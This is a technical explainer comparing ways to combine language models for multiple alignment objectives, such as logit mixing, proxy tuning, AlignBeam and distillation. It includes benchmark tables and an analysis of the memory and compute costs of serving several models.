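Averaging two models requires every parameter in one to have a counterpart in the other. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and Llama-2-13B has 40, and the layers also differ in width, so their parameters can't be paired. Logit mixing only requires that each token ID stand for the same piece of text in every model. The prompts can differ, so each model can receive its own prompt format, as long as all the models continue the same response.

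Shi and colleagues used this freedom to mix two 13-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter one. The two larger models were trained with DPO, TÜLU-2-HH-13B for safety and TÜLU-2-Ultra-13B for general quality. The smaller one, CodeTÜLU-2-7B, was trained to program with supervised fine-tuning. The table lists the coefficients in the order code, safety, quality.

| Model or mixture | Programming | School mathematics | Reasoning puzzles | Toxic responses (lower is better) |
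|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTÜLU-2-7B | 41.7% | 33.0% | 49.1% | 5.0% |
| TÜLU-2-HH-13B | 26.2% | 45.5% | 48.3% | 0.0% |
| TÜLU-2-Ultra-13B | 27.4% | 49.5% | 49.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0% | 48.5% | 55.7% | 0.01% |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4% | 49.0% | 55.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1% | 44.0% | 53.0% | 0.6% |

The paper highlights the last mixture, which improves on the code model by 7.9 to 33.3 per cent on the three tests other than toxicity. The 33.3 per cent gain is in mathematics, where the code model is weak and both 13B models still beat the mixture. The gain in programming is about six problems out of 164. The clearest success is in reasoning, where all three mixtures beat every specialist. However, the equal mixture is worse at programming than any of the models in it.

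Models of different sizes can't share a reference model, so the proof that logit mixing is optimal holds only relative to a geometric mixture of their separate reference models.

### Steering a large model with a small pair

A developer who can't afford to fine-tune a large model can fine-tune a small one and transfer the change. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, add the difference between a small model's logits after and before tuning to the logits of a large untuned model:

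z = z_large + (z_small, tuned − z_small, untuned)

The difference in brackets is the small model's implicit reward divided by β, up to a constant. Adding it to the large model's logits therefore approximates training the large model on the same reward, with the large model as the reference.

They used the 7B versions of Llama 2, with and without chat training, to steer the untuned 70B version:

| Test | 7B chat model alone | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B chat model |
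|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on open-ended instructions | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic responses (lower is better) | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Liu, Han and colleagues report that steering closes 88 per cent of the gap between the untuned and chat versions of the 70B model. Much of that gap is easy to close, because the untuned model barely answers questions, and the 7B chat model on its own closes about 76 per cent. Steering improves on the small model in this experiment, but it recovers only about half of the 70B chat model's gain in mathematics. When steered with a small model trained for programming, the 70B model scored slightly higher than the small one on one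 test (70.7 per cent against 68.9) and lower on another (50.6 against 53.6).

The same idea works with several objectives. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call it emulated fine-tuning. They used DPO to train two copies of Llama-2-7B, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and mixed their implicit rewards. Since the preference coefficients sum to one, the formula simplifies to

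z = w₁z_helpful + w₂z_harmless + (z_large − z_small)

This method is ordinary logit mixing of the two small specialists, plus a correction for what the large model learned in pre-training. GPT-4 judged the trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness to be better with Llama-2-70B as the large model than with the small specialists alone.

For two objectives, this method runs one 70B model and three 7B models for each token, or 91 billion parameters in all. Mixing two 70B specialists would take 140 billion. For five objectives, the totals are 112 billion and 350 billion, so the difference grows with the number of objectives.

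A company that tunes only small specialists, however, may lose some of the helpfulness it would get from tuning the large model. Mitchell and colleagues found that using a larger pre-trained model mostly made answers more factual, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mostly made them more helpful.

### Prompts in place of trained models

*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) avoids training specialists. Its method, MCA, runs one model with two prompts for each objective. The expert prompt is meant to elicit high-reward behaviour, and the adversarial prompt is meant to elicit the opposite.

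To write the prompts, they sample responses to a question and score them with a reward model. They show the model the best ones as examples to get better responses, and the worst ones to get worse responses. After a few rounds, they give GPT-4 the extremes and ask it for instructions that would produce each kind. During decoding, the probability of a token s is proportional to

w₁ · p(s | expert 1)/p(s | adversarial 1) + w₂ · p(s | expert 2)/p(s | adversarial 2)

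The formula averages the ratios instead of their logarithms, so it isn't a geometric mixture and MOD's proof doesn't cover it. A token that is very unlikely under both prompts can have a high ratio by accident, so the method considers only tokens with a reasonable probability under the expert prompt.

How close MCA comes to PPO training depends heavily on the model. On one set of dialogue prompts, MCA raised Llama-2-7B's helpfulness score from 0.47 to 1.03 and its harmlessness score from −0.17 to −0.03, while PPO raised them to 2.68 and 2.77. With the smaller Phi-2, MCA almost matched PPO on helpfulness (1.76 against 1.85) and beat it on harmlessness (−0.20 against −0.41).

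Adding an objective requires only a reward model and two more prompts. The developer stores one set of parameters, but with two objectives, the model has to process every token four times, once under each prompt.

### Models with different vocabularies

Many useful pairs of models don't share a vocabulary. A hospital might have a medical model built on Llama 3 and want to borrow the safety training of a Qwen model. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) built AlignBeam for this case. It mixes only the start of each response:

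1. Take the safe model's 50 most probable next tokens, turn each into text, and look up that text in the other model's vocabulary. By default, drop any that don't correspond to a single token there, which is about 12 per cent for models from different families.
2. Average the two models' probabilities for the tokens that remain. The default gives each model half the weight.
3. Start three responses with the three most probable tokens, and extend each by mixing for a few more tokens, usually six in all.
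4. Let the original model finish all three alone. A small judge model then returns the one it rates safest.

With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the safe model, AlignBeam changed how often the untuned Llama-3.1-8B refused:

| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B alone | With AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 17.5% | 94.4% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench-Standard) | 15.0% | 79.6% |
| Harmful requests in elaborate disguises (WildJailbreak) | 13.3% | 19.7% |
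| Harmless requests that look risky (OR-Bench-Hard) | 11.0% | 22.3% |
| Harmless requests (JBB-Benign) | 10.0% | 26.0% |

The average refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 38.1 to 91.5 per cent across five models, including models specialised in medicine, finance and mathematics. These figures count answers that contain stock phrases such as "I cannot", so they miss incoherent answers that are harmless. The average share of answers that the benchmark's own judge rated safe rose from 66.5 to 97.2 per cent, a smaller but still large improvement.

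However, the combined model refuses harmless requests more than twice as often. Giving the safe model less weight helps only a little and sacrifices much of the safety gain. In one test, cutting its share from 50 to 10 per cent reduced refusals of harmful requests from 91 to 38 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard fell only from 20.2 to 17.8 per cent. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the safe model's own tendency to refuse too much.

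The safe model's alignment also explains only part of the gain. With the safe model replaced by its version from before alignment training, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 69.4 per cent of AdvBench requests. A smaller safe model takes less compute to run, but it can lead to fewer refusals of harmful requests and more refusals of harmless ones. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, using a safe model with 0.5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion lowered the refusal rate on HarmBench, which tests harmful requests, from 94.6 to 70.7 per cent. It raised the rate on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests harmless requests that look harmful, from 41.1 to 62.8 per cent.

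Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a more general method, ByteSampler, in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. It converts any model with a BPE tokenizer, the common type, into one that predicts bytes, the units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. ByteSampler finds every valid sequence of tokens that could cover the text so far, groups the sequences by the byte that comes next, and adds up their probabilities. The converted models all use the same 256 possible bytes, so one can mix their predictions or use a pair of models to steer another.

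Mixing by the byte can change the result, however. In the wasps' nest example with three first tokens, "Spray" and "Sorry" both begin with S. Both specialists therefore give S a probability of 71 per cent and B a probability of 29 per cent, and so does any mixture of them. The disagreement appears only at the second letter, when "Before" is no longer available:

| First word | Logit mixing by token | Logit mixing by byte |
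|---|---|---|
| Spray | 37.5% | 60.0% |
| Before | 55.6% | 29.0% |
| Sorry | 6.9% | 11.0% |

This is the same error that token-level mixing makes with complete responses, but here it occurs inside a single word. Mixing by the byte is also slower. ByteSampler adds an average of 0.72 token evaluations per prediction, far fewer than earlier exact methods without caching, but generating text this way requires a prediction for every byte. At about four bytes per English token, each model in the mixture needs roughly three extra evaluations per token.

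### The cost of K models

If specialists have 8 billion parameters each, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, one model's parameters occupy 16 GB and those of K models occupy 16 × K GB.

Each model also needs an attention cache. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token, it stores a key and a value for each earlier token at every layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers, so one token takes

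2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

The key-value cache for an 8,000-token conversation takes about 1.05 GB. Specialist models can't share a cache, because their different parameters produce different keys and values for the same text.

Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 16 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters, plus a smaller amount for attention. With one user, the speed is usually limited by memory rather than arithmetic, because the GPU has to read all the parameters from its memory for every token. Reading 16 GB at 3.2 terabytes per second takes 5 milliseconds.

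| | One merged model | K mixed models | Five mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for parameters | 16 GB | 16K GB | 80 GB |
| Cache for 8,000 tokens | 1.05 GB | 1.05K GB | 5.2 GB |
| Operations per token | 16 billion | 16K billion | 80 billion |
| Time per token, models run in turn | 5 ms | 5K ms | 25 ms |
| Time per token, one GPU per model | 5 ms | Slightly over 5 ms | Slightly over 5 ms |

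Running the models in parallel removes most of the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation, since five models use five GPUs where a single model would use one. At each step, the GPUs have to exchange logits and wait for the slowest model. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each model's logits take only about 256 kilobytes, which a fast connection between GPUs can easily handle.

Measured times are somewhat longer than these estimates. Liu and colleagues report that DeRa, which mixes two models of equal size, doubles decoding time and memory. When Liu, Han and colleagues steered a 13B model with two 7B models, they measured a slowdown of 2.3 to 2.5 times, compared with the 2.1 times expected from parameter counts. For the 70B model, they measured 1.4 to 1.6 times, compared with an expected 1.2. These tests ran the models one after another. In a pilot test with three GPUs in parallel,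 the steered model took about as long as an ordinary tuned one.

### What low-rank adapters save

Shi and colleagues suggest reducing MOD's memory use with low-rank adapters on a shared base model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-16 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices has about 42 million parameters, or 84 MB. Five specialists then need 16.4 GB for their parameters, including the shared base, instead of 80 GB.

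Adapters can also save time. The GPU can treat the five versions of a conversation as a batch, reading the shared parameters once and applying them to all five. For a single user, mixing five adapters can therefore be nearly as fast as running one model.

But adapters don't reduce the arithmetic. After the first adapted layer, the specialists' internal states differ, so each needs its own pass through all the later layers and its own attention cache. On a busy server, where arithmetic or cache memory is the limit, five adapters can still use almost five times as much server capacity as one.

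A developer can reduce the compute needed to run several specialists by adapting only the last few layers. If five specialists share the first 24 of 32 layers, each token takes 24 + 5 × 8 = 64 layer computations instead of 160, which is twice the compute of one model instead of five times. The shared layers also need only one cache. However, adapting fewer layers restricts what the specialists can learn.

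### Faster ways to mix

Speculative decoding reduces the number of times a large model has to run. In Mitchell and colleagues' version, the small tuned model writes a block of several tokens. The large model and the small untuned model then each process the whole block in one pass, which gives the mixture's prediction at every position. The program keeps the tokens before the first mismatch with the mixture's prediction, replaces the mismatched token and continues from there.

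The shortcut doesn't change the output. With blocks of eight tokens, the speed rose from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second on one set of questions, compared with 9.3 for the 70B model by itself. Blocks of 16 were slightly slower than blocks of eight, since a disagreement wastes more of a long block.

Specialists of equal size would gain less. Suppose one of two specialists writes blocks of four tokens, and the mixture accepts each token with a probability of 0.9. Each block then takes five passes and yields an average of 3.4 tokens. That is about 27 per cent fewer passes than the 6.9 that ordinary mixing would need for the same number of tokens. On two GPUs, running both models in parallel for every token would be faster.

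Another way to reduce computation is to mix outputs only at the positions where mixing affects the response most. Liu, Han and colleagues found that steering changed the most probable token at only 14 to 25 per cent of positions, most often near the start of a response. AlignBeam relies on a similar pattern for refusals. In one test, mixing for just three tokens raised the refusal rate on AdvBench to 92.7 per cent, compared with 97.3 per cent for 20 tokens.

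Mixing only the first few tokens doesn't always work. One math language model began with a refusal but then answered the harmful request anyway, so Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens for that model. The weak results on WildJailbreak also suggest that a few tokens aren't enough when the harmful part of a request is well disguised. When Liu, Han and colleagues steered an untuned model only at the start, it tended to repeat itself endlessly.

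By default, AlignBeam takes 4.6 to 6.6 times as long to run as the original model, mostly because it completes three responses. With a single response, it takes about twice as long and keeps roughly 80 per cent of the safety gain. Proxy tuning took 4.9 to 5.4 times as long in the same tests, but this figure also includes generating three candidates.

Sampling each token from one randomly chosen model takes less compute, but it works only for averages of probabilities, so it can't speed up MOD. Training a single model to imitate the mixture would remove the overhead of running several models, but it would require another training run.

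### Many users with different preferences

Merging produces a separate set of parameters for every balance between objectives. With two objectives and steps of 0.1, the 11 possible merged models take 176 GB, while mixing needs only the two specialists, which take 32 GB. With three objectives, the 66 possible merged models take 1,056 GB, while the three specialists take 48 GB.

However, a company doesn't have to keep a model ready for every balance, only for those in use at the same moment. If two specialists are already in GPU memory, averaging them means reading 32 GB and writing 16 GB, which takes about 15 milliseconds at 3.2 terabytes per second.

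Let P be that number, and let C be the size in gigabytes of one model's attention caches for all open conversations. Leaving out any stored copies of the specialists, merging needs 16P + C gigabytes. Mixing needs K(16 + C), because every model keeps a cache for every conversation. The two are equal when

P = K + (K − 1) · C/16

With 50 conversations of 8,000 tokens each, C is about 52 GB. For two objectives, the formula gives 5.3, so mixing takes less memory when at least six balances are in use. For five objectives, it gives 18.1, so mixing takes less memory only with at least 19 balances.

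These totals are also roughly the amounts of data that the GPUs must read to produce one more token in every conversation. When reading is the bottleneck, the method with the smaller total is therefore generally faster. When arithmetic is the bottleneck, merging is faster, because mixing always requires K times as much arithmetic.

In long conversations, merging needs less memory than mixing even if every user wants a different balance. In that case, each new user adds one full model and one cache under merging, but K caches, one per objective, under mixing. With five objectives, the four extra caches take up more memory than the 16 GB model once conversations exceed about 30,500 tokens. With two objectives, the threshold is about 122,000 tokens.

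Adapters change the result completely. The company doesn't need to build a merged adapter for each user, because it can apply the coefficients inside each layer. For an input x to a layer with frozen matrix W, the output is

Wx + w₁B₁(A₁x) + w₂B₂(A₂x)

This is exactly what the layer would output if the developer averaged the adapters' products and added the result to W. Each user in a batch can have different coefficients, and the server stores only the original K adapters. Five adapters of rank 16 add less than 3 per cent to the arithmetic, and each conversation needs only one cache. Merging this way therefore takes less computation and memory than mixing for any number of users and balances.

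Serving software that can't do this needs a separate merged adapter for each balance of objectives, but the disadvantage is small. An 84 MB adapter takes as much memory as the extra cache needed to mix two models over 640 tokens. A merged adapter that preserves the average of the products exactly can be twice as large, which raises the break-even point to 1,280 tokens. Merging would still use less memory for most longer conversations.

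### Who has access to what

Merging requires the weights of every specialist, so it works with a company's own models and with models whose weights are public. Mixing can work with a model that someone else hosts, but only if its interface returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. Many commercial interfaces return log-probabilities for only a few tokens, or for none.

When Liu, Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, its interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most probable tokens and couldn't continue a partly written response. They therefore couldn't add a token of their choice and ask for the next one, which restricted them to questions with single-token answers. They used multiple-choice questions about recent news, and steering with a 7B model trained on relevant articles raised accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent.

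A hosted model also adds a network delay to every token. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, the delay adds 25 seconds to a 500-token response.

Where the interface does return full logits, two companies could mix their models' outputs without sharing parameters, which merging doesn't allow. Each would run its own specialist, and they would exchange only predictions.

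## Can the two methods be combined, or a mixture be trained into one model?

Both are possible. A developer can merge models and then steer the merged model during decoding, or mix a merged model's logits with those of one of the original models. A developer can also train a single model to copy a mixture, which avoids running several models but fixes the balance between objectives. Another option is to use mixing only to search for good settings, then train one model with them.

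### Merging first, then guiding

MAGE, the method of Xie and colleagues, merges models twice for each set of preference coefficients. The first stage builds a base model with Bone Soup, which averages models trained on blends of the rewards. The second stage averages the value models for the separate objectives into one guide. At each token, the guide then adjusts the base model's probabilities:

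π(s) ∝ π_base(s) · exp(γ · V(s))

V(s) is the guide's score for token s, and γ sets the strength of the guidance. Xie and colleagues used validation prompts to choose γ from five values between 0.1 and 5.

An explicit guide scores every token in the vocabulary in a single pass, which avoids a separate pass for each candidate. To train it, Xie and colleagues took complete responses and taught the model to predict the final reward at every token. This took an average of 22 GPU hours per objective. An implicit guide needs no extra training, because it compares a merged model from the first stage with the reference model. In logits, the rule is

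z = z_base + γ · (z_guide − z_ref)

which has the same form as steering a large model with a small tuned and untuned pair.

Xie and colleagues argue for rebuilding the base model for each preference, although guiding one fixed model for every user would be simpler. Guidance only reweights the tokens that the base model proposes, so if the likely tokens all suit a different preference, only poor options are available. They tested this on the trade-off between faithfulness and quality in summaries, using three fixed base models: the reference model and two models trained on one reward each. Each fixed model's results stayed within a small region at every guidance strength, while the rebuilt models covered a wider and better range.

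In theory, a fixed base model is enough because reweighting the reference model with exact values gives the optimum for any weighted reward. In practice, value models make errors, and γ multiplies them. A base model that is already close to the user's preference needs less correction, which is probably why rebuilding it helps.

The next table gives the two stages' separate contributions, calculated from the hypervolumes. The first results column compares Bone Soup with Rewarded soups, and the other two show what a merged guide adds to Bone Soup.

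| Task | Better base model | Adding an explicit guide | Adding an implicit guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | +13.5% | +2.4% | +4.3% |
| Helpful and humorous | +10.8% | +6.7% | +2.1% |
| Faithful and good summary | +25.1% | −2.4% | +6.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the better base model. Xie and colleagues report that guidance adds 8.13 per cent on average. This appears to be the average of 4.4, 15.8 and 4.2 per cent, but the first two figures come from running a separate value model for each objective. Merged explicit guides add 2.2 per cent on average, and merged implicit guides add 4.2 per cent.

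Whether the implicit or explicit guide works better depends on how well each was trained. The implicit guide for humour was noisy because it came from the humour specialist, whose training was unstable, whereas the explicit humour model learned quickly. The explicit model for faithfulness took much longer to train and its accuracy fluctuated, which may be why explicit guidance made the summaries worse.

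The implicit guides in the table use Bone Soup's coefficients, which raised the hypervolume by 0.4 to 2.1 per cent compared with plain averaging. If the guide and the base model average the same models with the same coefficients, they are the same model. The rule then becomes

z = (1 + γ) · z_base − γ · z_ref

This is DeRa with λ = 1 + γ, so the guidance has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. Some of the implicit guide's gain may therefore come from moving further from the reference model rather than from a better balance between the rewards.

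MAGE runs two models per token with a merged explicit guide and three with a merged implicit guide, regardless of the number of objectives. MOD also runs two models when there are two objectives, and Xie and colleagues measured similar running times for MOD and both merged versions of MAGE. The beam search that improved MAGE's summaries nearly doubles the running time at its best setting.

### Mixing a merged model with an original one

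In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods differently. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting values, reordered the units of one network to match the other's, and averaged the weights. For networks 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way from one network to the other raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving towards random parameters equally far away gave no improvement, so the gain depends on moving towards another trained network.

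Their method, weight-prediction mixed ensembling, mixes the logits of such a merged network with those of one of the originals. For networks A and B,

z = (1 − c) · z(θ_A + α(θ_B − θ_A)) + c · z_B

The coefficient α sets B's share of the merged network, and c sets B's share of the output mixture. Setting α to zero gives ordinary logit mixing, and setting c to zero gives weight interpolation.

Any gain this formula has over well-tuned logit mixing must come from the difference between averaging weights and mixing logits. If the two were exactly equivalent, the formula would reduce to logit mixing with a coefficient of 1 − (1 − c)(1 − α) for B, which one could choose directly. Kiss and colleagues found that the two methods differed substantially. Near network A, averaging weights changed the logits in a clearly different direction from mixing them.

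They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and chose the coefficients using separate validation images. The table gives accuracy after 60 passes through the training data and after the full 250.

| Method | 60 passes | 250 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Single network (average of the two) | 89.99% | 94.96% |
| Weight interpolation | 91.27% | 95.16% |
| Logit mixing | 92.37% | 95.79% |
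| Weight-prediction mixed ensembling | 92.61% | 95.85% |

The gain over logit mixing is 0.06 percentage points for fully trained networks, or about 6 images in 10,000, and 0.24 points for partly trained ones. The new method runs two networks, as logit mixing does, so it needs no extra computation beyond making the merged network and tuning a second coefficient.

The same result might not hold for alignment and would need to be tested there. Both classifiers learned the same task, so each image had one correct answer and the method only had to reduce mistakes. Helpfulness and harmlessness models can differ because their goals conflict. The formula would also make the user's preference harder to set, because two coefficients determine the balance. With α = 0.1 and c = 0.3, for example, model B's influence would be about 37 per cent if averaging weights approximated mixing outputs. Otherwise,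 its influence would be unknown.

### Training one model to copy the mixture

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the predictions of another model, the teacher. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, use a DeRa mixture as the teacher. The student starts as a copy of the reference model, and training minimises

KL(π_student ‖ softmax(λ · z_aligned + (1 − λ) · z_ref))

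at each token of existing responses. The reference and aligned models both have to run during training, but afterwards the developer needs only the student.

Zhu and colleagues used this to shorten the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Their aligned model was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which other developers had made from the same small model with 3,800 GPU hours of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained each student for only 200 steps, with 16 examples per step. The tests were two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and MATH-500, a set of 500 other problems. The last column shows how much shorter the responses were than the reference model's.

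| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0% | 19.6% | 80.2% | – |
| Aligned model | 37.5% | 30.4% | 85.2% | 33.9% |
| Student, λ = 0.5 | 38.3% | 28.8% | 83.7% | 17.4% |
| Student, λ = 1.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 85.2% | 37.5% |
| Student, λ = 2 | 37.5% | 28.3% | 85.0% | 42.1% |
| Student, λ = 5 | 31.3% | 27.5% | 84.0% | 47.8% |
| Student, λ = 10 | 29.6% | 25.0% | 81.6% | 50.8% |
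| λ = 2, repeated once | 29.2% | 25.0% | 81.4% | 54.6% |
| λ = 2, repeated twice | 14.6% | 15.4% | 75.9% | 60.5% |

The student trained with λ = 1.5 matched or beat the aligned model on all three tests while giving shorter responses. On AIME 2024, it gave only 9 more correct answers than the aligned model in 240 attempts (eight at each of 30 problems), so that lead may be luck. Still, the results show that a short training run can put a DeRa mixture into one model without an obvious loss of accuracy.

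The paper's main result is a 54.6 per cent reduction in tokens with no loss of performance. This student gave two fewer correct answers than the reference model on AIME 2024 but did better on the other two tests. It was less accurate than the aligned model on all three.

To get that result, Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure with the first student in place of the aligned model. If each student copied its teacher exactly, the values of λ would multiply, so two rounds at λ = 2 would match one round at λ = 4. Instead, response lengths fell by more than they did at λ = 10. After a third round, which should have matched λ = 8, accuracy was far below that of the student trained at λ = 10. The copies are therefore not exact, and their errors build up over the rounds.

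A student also learns the teacher's errors. DeRa and MOD mix outputs one token at a time, so even a student that matched them perfectly would reproduce the errors of token-level mixing.

The main drawback of distillation is that the student has one value of λ built into its parameters. A user who later wants a different balance needs another student, and the developer must keep the original models to train it. Two hundred training steps take little compute compared with repeating the reinforcement learning, but covering two objectives at intervals of 0.1 would still require nine students for the intermediate settings. Distillation therefore suits a company that wants one balance for many users better than one that offers each user a choice.

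With several objectives, the teacher could be a MOD mixture of all the specialists. Zhu and colleagues varied only the strength of one kind of training, so their experiments don't show how well a student would copy a compromise between conflicting rewards.

### Keeping the adjustment inside one model

Zhu and colleagues also have a version that remains adjustable, called InRa. It copies the model's first layer, initializes the copy to pass its input through unchanged, and places it before the original layers. Training changes only this extra layer. At inference, InRa runs each input through the model with and without the extra layer, then mixes the two sets of logits using λ.

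For Qwen2.5-7B, the extra layer has 222 million parameters, about 3 per cent of the model. Training it took 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours 35 minutes for the whole model. With λ = 1, the model with the extra layer won 45.1 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, while the model fully trained with DPO won 45.5 per cent.

InRa stores one model but needs about as much computation as mixing two. The two paths differ from the first layer onwards, so each token takes two passes through nearly the whole network and needs two attention caches. Adapting only the last layers would let the paths share most of the computation. But those layers were the least useful for alignment in a test on Llama-3.1-8B, where training the last three gave a win rate of 10.4 per cent, compared with 24.8 per cent for training the first layer alone.

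The reasoning experiments show that an adjustable setting can still behave like a switch. Zhu and colleagues trained the extra layer on short solutions, so that a higher λ would make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reason less:

| λ | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 55.0% | 11,224 |
| 0 | 51.7% | 10,576 |
| 0.25 | 47.5% | 9,942 |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 8,718 |
| 0.75 | 11.3% | 712 |
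| 1 | 11.3% | 619 |

As the coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the response length falls by 92 per cent and most of the accuracy is lost. Few users would want a setting much above 0.5 for these problems. The negative coefficient is more useful. It moves the model away from short answers, and accuracy rose on all three mathematics tests, by an average of 4 percentage points.

The dialogue experiments give a reason to keep λ adjustable. The extra layer was trained on single exchanges, and strengthening its effect made Qwen2.5-7B worse at follow-up questions. Its second answers on MT-Bench scored 5.58 out of 10 with λ = 2 throughout, and 7.71 when Zhu and colleagues lowered λ to 0.3 for the second answer. With a distilled student, λ couldn't be changed mid-conversation.

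Ordinary DeRa with two fully trained models scored 8.28 on the second answers at λ = 2, and it also won more comparisons on Arena-Hard (58.0 per cent to InRa's 50.3). On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, however, InRa did slightly better than DeRa on Arena-Hard at the same setting. InRa takes less compute to train, but it can therefore do worse than DeRa when extrapolating, though not always.

### Searching by mixing, then training once

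A developer who wants a single fixed balance can use mixing to find it. Liu and colleagues suggest trying many penalty strengths with DeRa and retraining only at the promising ones. The search requires running two models at a time, but the final model takes no more compute to run than usual. Unlike a distilled student, it learns from the reward or preference data, so it doesn't copy the mixture's errors.

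They tried this with Zephyr-7B, whose developers had trained it with β = 0.1. On MT-Bench, the DeRa mixture was close to its best score at λ = 0.5, which corresponds to a penalty of β = 0.2. Liu and colleagues expected a stronger penalty to preserve more of the reference model's ability in mathematics, so they retrained Zephyr with β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original. It did much better in mathematics:

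| Test | Reference model | Original (β = 0.1) | Retrained (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 36.5% | 12.7% | 30.0% |
| Misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | 43.6% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| Average of six tests | 59.8% | 59.2% | 61.6% |

Retraining recovered nearly three-quarters of the mathematical ability that the original alignment training had removed. The average rose only because of this, since the total score on the other five tests fell slightly. The example supports the search method, but the choice of λ = 0.5 also relied on the guess about mathematics, because the mixture scored about as well or better on MT-Bench at λ = 1. A developer could check such a guess before retraining by also testing the mixture on mathematics.

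The same search works for several objectives. A developer can test MOD with different coefficients on validation prompts, choose the best result and retrain once on the corresponding weighted reward. If the specialists had different penalties, each reward's true share is proportional to its mixing coefficient divided by its specialist's penalty. The matching penalty for retraining is

β = 1 / (c₁/β₁ + … + cₙ/βₙ)

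where c₁ to cₙ are the mixing coefficients and β₁ to βₙ the specialists' penalties. For an equal mixture of specialists with penalties of 0.1 and 0.2, the developer should therefore retrain with reward coefficients of 2/3 and 1/3 and a penalty of about 0.13.

If the final model will be a weight average, searching over weight averages directly is better, because the best setting for MOD may work poorly for merging. Testing a weight average also takes less compute than testing a mixture, because it runs as a single model.
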